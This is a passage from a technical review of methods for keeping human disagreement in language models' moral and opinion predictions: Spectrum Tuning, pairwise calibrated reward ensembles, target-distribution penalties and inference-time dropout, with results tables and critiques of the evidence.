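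This procedure trains a model to match the spread of answers. Suppose 60% of a population calls an act acceptable, and the model has seen only the description. If it gives "acceptable" a probability of $q$, its average log loss is lowest where $0.6/q = 0.4/(1-q)$, which gives $q = 0.6$. A model that gave "acceptable" a probability of 0.98 would have a loss of 1.58 instead of 0.67. Training for reward alone does not penalize this mismatch. For the second and later answers, the model also has to use the person's earlier answers, for example by expecting stricter views from someone who has been strict so far.

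Ordinary instruction tuning uses the same kind of loss, so the loss alone can't explain the difference. The usual instruction data pair each request with one good answer, and a model that matches those data perfectly will reproduce the habits of one assistant. Sorensen and colleagues tested the importance of the data by training on 3,900 examples in the same format. When the examples were questions with correct answers, the average distance from the target distributions was 0.111. With the same number of examples from their own collection it was 0.086, and with all 38,800 it was 0.069. The base models scored 0.083. (Centaur, the model tuned on psychology experiments, also counts only people's responses in its loss.)

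In another run, the researchers applied Spectrum Tuning to the finished chat models. It reduced their average distance from 0.228 to 0.069, the same distance it reached when starting from base models. A fairly small amount of further training could therefore undo post-training's effect on the spread of answers.

### Right as often, but far too sure

Sorensen and colleagues also compared three base models (Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, Qwen 3 with 14 billion and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion) with their developers' tuned versions. The tuned versions, which they call "instruction-tuned", are finished chat models, so the comparison covers all of post-training. Each model predicted the next answer from a description and some earlier answers. Accuracy was significantly lower after tuning in 35 of 76 comparisons and significantly higher in 7, and nearly all the rest showed no significant change.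 Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what developers train chat models for.

On eight standard tests with correct answers, such as reading comprehension, the chat models' accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2, so they had not simply become worse at learning from examples.

The World Values Survey shows what went wrong. The models predicted individual respondents' answers from up to 21 of their earlier ones:

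| Version | Gemma: loss, accuracy | Qwen: loss, accuracy | Llama: loss, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.50, 42.1% | 1.74, 41.1% | 1.57, 41.6% |
| Chat | 4.10, 40.4% | 4.35, 40.6% | 1.76, 39.4% |
| Spectrum-tuned | 1.36, 42.6% | 1.48, 44.3% | 1.42, 41.7% |

Gemma's three versions picked the person's answer about equally often, but the chat version was much too confident when it was wrong. Even if its loss were zero on the 40% it got right, its loss on the rest would average 6.9, which corresponds to giving the person's answer a probability of about one in a thousand. The Spectrum-tuned version gave the highest probability to almost the same answers but left a sensible amount for the others. Its probabilities were off by 0.006 on average, compared with 0.223 for the chat version.

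Llama lost much less in post-training than Gemma and Qwen did, so the loss seems to depend on the developer's post-training method. But the prompts also differed, because the researchers used whichever of three formats suited each chat model best. Llama got raw text, while Gemma and Qwen got a detailed chat prompt.

To test predictions for whole populations, the researchers compared each model's probabilities with a known distribution on seven datasets kept out of training. They measured the gap with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the square of the Jensen-Shannon distance. Spectrum Tuning did better than the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, about the same in 10 and worse in one. On GlobalOpinionQA, Gemma's divergence was 0.094 for the base model, 0.270 for the chat model and 0.077 after Spectrum Tuning. The chat models did worse than the base models in all but one case, the Llama chat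 model's predictions of balls drawn from an urn, although the paper says they did worse on every task.

The Spectrum-tuned models improve only modestly on the base models in divergence, which considers only the probability that a model gives to valid answers. Base models give valid answers just half of their probability, while the Spectrum-tuned models give them more than 90%. A researcher simulating a survey would notice that difference more than the small gain in divergence.

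### Several reward models instead of one

Spectrum Tuning avoids rewards altogether. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, keep them but replace the single reward model with several, each of which has a share of the vote. If 60% of raters prefer one reply to another, reward models with 60% of the total weight should rank it higher. For reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_k$ with weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k$ that add up to 1, the predicted share is

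$$\hat p = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\,\mathbb{1}[\,r_j(y_1) > r_j(y_2)\,]$$

The set is pairwise calibrated to within $\varepsilon$ if the average squared difference between $\hat p$ and the true share is at most $\varepsilon$.

Developers would then train a separate language model on each reward function. For the missed wedding, one model might call the guest's choice acceptable 98% of the time and another 2% of the time. If users get the first model with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, 59.6% of the answers they see are "acceptable". The mixture keeps almost exactly the original split, even though each model is as one-sided as ordinary RLHF would make it.

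In theory, a small set of reward functions is enough. If developers could pick $k$ raters at random and copy each one's preferences into a reward function, the average squared error would be $p(1-p)/k$, where $p$ is the share of all raters who prefer a given response. This is never more than $1/(4k)$, so 25 reward functions would typically give an estimate within about 10 percentage points of the true share. Halpern and colleagues prove more generally that a number of reward functions proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ always suffices to keep the average squared error below $\varepsilon$, and that developers can remove the most extreme ones with a limited loss of accuracy. However, finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard even for a single prompt, so an efficient method for every case almost certainly doesn't exist.

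The researchers therefore build an approximate set one model at a time:

1. Train a reward model on the share of raters who preferred each reply, not on the majority label.
2. Calculate how far the current set's prediction is from the true share on each pair.
3. Train the next reward model on those errors.
4. Recalculate all the weights and repeat.

They did this with Llama 3 on four datasets of chat replies and summaries. On new prompts, two to four reward models had a lower error than any single reward model that only ranks replies could achieve, and the gains levelled off at around six models.

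Beating the single-model limit is less impressive than it sounds, because two models can sometimes do it without learning anything about which pairs divide people. If a share $p$ of raters is in the majority, a single ranking has a squared error of at least $(1-p)^2$. Two reward models that always disagreed, with half the weight each, would predict 50% for every pair and have an error of $(p-0.5)^2$. The second error minus the first is $p - 0.75$, so the two models would beat the limit on any dataset where the average majority is below 75%, such as MultiPref (63%) and HelpSteer2 (74%). The result on Reddit summaries, where the average majority is 84%, is better evidence that the method learns something about which pairs divide people. The remaining dataset had an average majority of 76%, but its ratings came from scoring models, not people.

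The limit also does not account for the size of the difference between a reward model's scores for two replies. A single Bradley-Terry model can represent a 60/40 vote with that difference. Halpern and colleagues count only the ranking because they think it largely determines what a trained model does, which is reasonable when later training exaggerates small differences. They had their reward models rank 100 possible replies to each of 50 prompts and found that the rankings differed, but they did not train any language models on the rewards.

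Even a perfectly calibrated set would not show who holds which views. If 60% of raters accept skipping the wedding and 60% accept refusing to pay a brother's school fees, the votes don't show whether the same people accept both. Many sets fit the data equally well, and some could combine opinions that hardly anyone holds at the same time.

### Writing the split into the objective

A third approach keeps one model and one reward but adds a second penalty. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, let the developer choose a target mix of views and penalise the model for moving away from it. Let β be the price of moving away from the starting model, as before, and γ the price of moving away from the target. (The paper uses the inverses of both.) With two possible verdicts, the best policy's log odds are a weighted average:

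$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{\beta \ln(\text{RLHF odds}) + \gamma \ln(\text{target odds})}{\beta+\gamma}$$

With an evenly divided starting model, a 60/40 vote and a β of 0.1, ordinary RLHF gives the majority verdict 98% of the time. A target of 60/40 would change that as follows:

| γ | Majority verdict |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 | 68% |
| 10 | 61% |

Among replies that give the same verdict, training still favours the ones that raters like best. In principle, a developer could reward clear and kind answers without removing the minority verdict.

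The practical version is less precise. One language model identifies the prompts that involve the disputed value, and another rates where each reply stands on it. Reliable percentages for a single prompt would take many samples, so the method pools the ratings from all relevant prompts and compares the overall percentages with the target. A model could therefore meet a 60/40 target by always answering "acceptable" on six of ten dilemmas and "unacceptable" on the other four, without reproducing disagreement on any of them. Dierking and colleagues consider the pooled target more natural because few people ask the same question repeatedly. They tested the method in only two settings, both with questions about cultural values. In each, it pushed one value towards the rewarded side and moved the spread of answers on another closer to its target.

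The same paper contains a more thorough experiment on whether narrowing is permanent. The researchers trained models towards one side of six cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, and they gradually lost the ability to take the other side even when told to. By the end of training, Llama 3.1 could hardly do so. The researchers then trained it briefly to identify which answer expresses which view. Its ability to take either side on request rose from near zero to over 90%, while its default view stayed mostly the same. The questions in this later training closely resembled the test prompts, which may have helped. Still, it seems possible for a model to keep a strong default view and express other views when asked.

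### Adding noise to a finished model

In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026) studied uncertainty in Moral Machine dilemmas without training any models. They applied dropout to 32 open models as they answered, randomly switching off 5% or 10% of the attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others.

At 10%, the factor weights of 24 models moved closer to people's, those of seven moved further away, and those of one stayed the same. The average distance fell from 1.30 to 1.16. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 had the best result, going from 0.69 to 0.52.

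Much of this improvement may mean little. Choosing answers by coin flip gives a distance of about 1.1 from people, and 22 of the 32 models started further away than that. Random noise pulls factor weights towards zero, so it would bring those models closer to people even if it destroyed their judgment. The other ten models are more informative, and nine of them also moved closer. This fits the finding that large models often favour the same side as people but much too strongly.

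Kwon and colleagues attribute the gains to reduced overconfidence, but their own measurements make this doubtful. They split uncertainty into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\overline{H(p)}}_{\text{within each dilemma}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{between dilemmas}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model chooses "Case 1", and the bar means an average over dilemmas. A model that always chooses "Case 1" with 99% confidence has a total of 0.08 bits, all of it within dilemmas. If it chose "Case 1" in half of the dilemmas and "Case 2" in the other half, with the same confidence, the total would be 1 bit and the part within dilemmas would still be 0.08 bits.

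Dropout raised the total uncertainty and the part between dilemmas, but the part within dilemmas hardly changed. The models were therefore about as sure of each individual verdict as before, and mainly divided their answers more evenly between the two labels. Dropout may have reduced the bias toward one label that Oh and Demberg found, or it may have led the models to give confident but arbitrary answers, and neither change closely resembles a person's hesitation over a dilemma.

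A small check with three human annotators was inconclusive. Dropout reduced the average squared error of the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 from 0.369 to 0.263. If the choices were coded as 0 and 1, a program that always answered "50%" would have an error of at most 0.25, which is lower than the model's error with dropout.

Dropout also worsened the match on some factors, including age and species. Kwon and colleagues conclude that models should ideally learn moral uncertainty from their training data, not from noise added afterwards.

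### What the methods cost and what they were tested on

Spectrum Tuning keeps disagreement largely at the expense of chat ability. For Gemma, the scores on three common tests were:

| Test | Base | Chat | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (quality of chat replies) | 6.9 | 53.8 | 5.9 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 43.6% | 80.6% | 40.7% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 44.8% | 59.2% | 45.8% |

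The Spectrum-tuned model is about as useful as the base model. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, says that the method improves instruction-following. The models do give valid answers to a described task far more often, but Gemma's and Qwen's IFEval scores do not improve. The models also follow any description, however harmful, because their training includes no refusals.

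Sorensen and colleagues did not train for chat, so these figures don't prove that usefulness and disagreement are incompatible. Developers might be able to combine the two, or they might have to keep a separate model for each. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters. Pairwise calibration needs several people to judge each pair of replies, but most preference datasets have only one. Developers also have to store and run several models. Keeping raters' disagreements in the data can have other benefits, though, and it worked better than majority voting in the group-feedback experiment by Ali and colleagues.

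Describing a person's values in the prompt is cheaper than retraining the model. Sorensen's written value profiles kept over 70% of the useful information in examples of a rater's own judgments.

There is little evidence on how these methods affect moral verdicts. Spectrum Tuning's training data include about 1,080 examples from a collection of moral judgments and values, less than 3% of the total. Some of the GlobalOpinionQA test questions ask whether acts such as violence are ever justifiable, but the paper does not score them separately. Pairwise calibration has not been tested on moral cases. The dropout study used moral cases but did not train any models. Researchers could fill this gap by testing base, chat and Spectrum-tuned versions of one model on the Reddit dilemmas that Russo and colleagues collected, and comparing the results with the share of people who called each act acceptable.

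### Whether advice should vary at all

A good match on such a test would be more useful for simulating opinion than for giving advice. If a model reproduced a 60/40 split by sampling, two people who asked the same question would get opposite verdicts 48% of the time ($2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4$). Kwon and colleagues warn that such variation could be undesirable when the stakes are high, and ask whether machines should copy human judgment at all. Halpern and colleagues say that on highly contested issues, a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often safer than an answer calibrated to public opinion.

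A model that always sides with the 60% also creates a problem, because if millions of people consult it, the view held by the other 40% disappears from the advice they get. *Consistency Is Not Validity (2026)* trained a model to argue moral dilemmas from literature, using the model's own ratings of the arguments as the reward, and found that training can increase consistency without improving moral judgment.

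An answer that sets out several views avoids both random verdicts and the loss of the minority view. Dierking and colleagues also want models to adapt to the user, and think context should be able to override a model's default view. Their experiments suggest that this requires training that preserves the views the model doesn't favour, but doesn't require random verdicts.

Methods that train towards a chosen mix of views also do not determine what the mix should be. The mathematics works equally well whether the developer chooses the split in a national survey, an even division among the views it considers reasonable, or a target that excludes a common prejudice.
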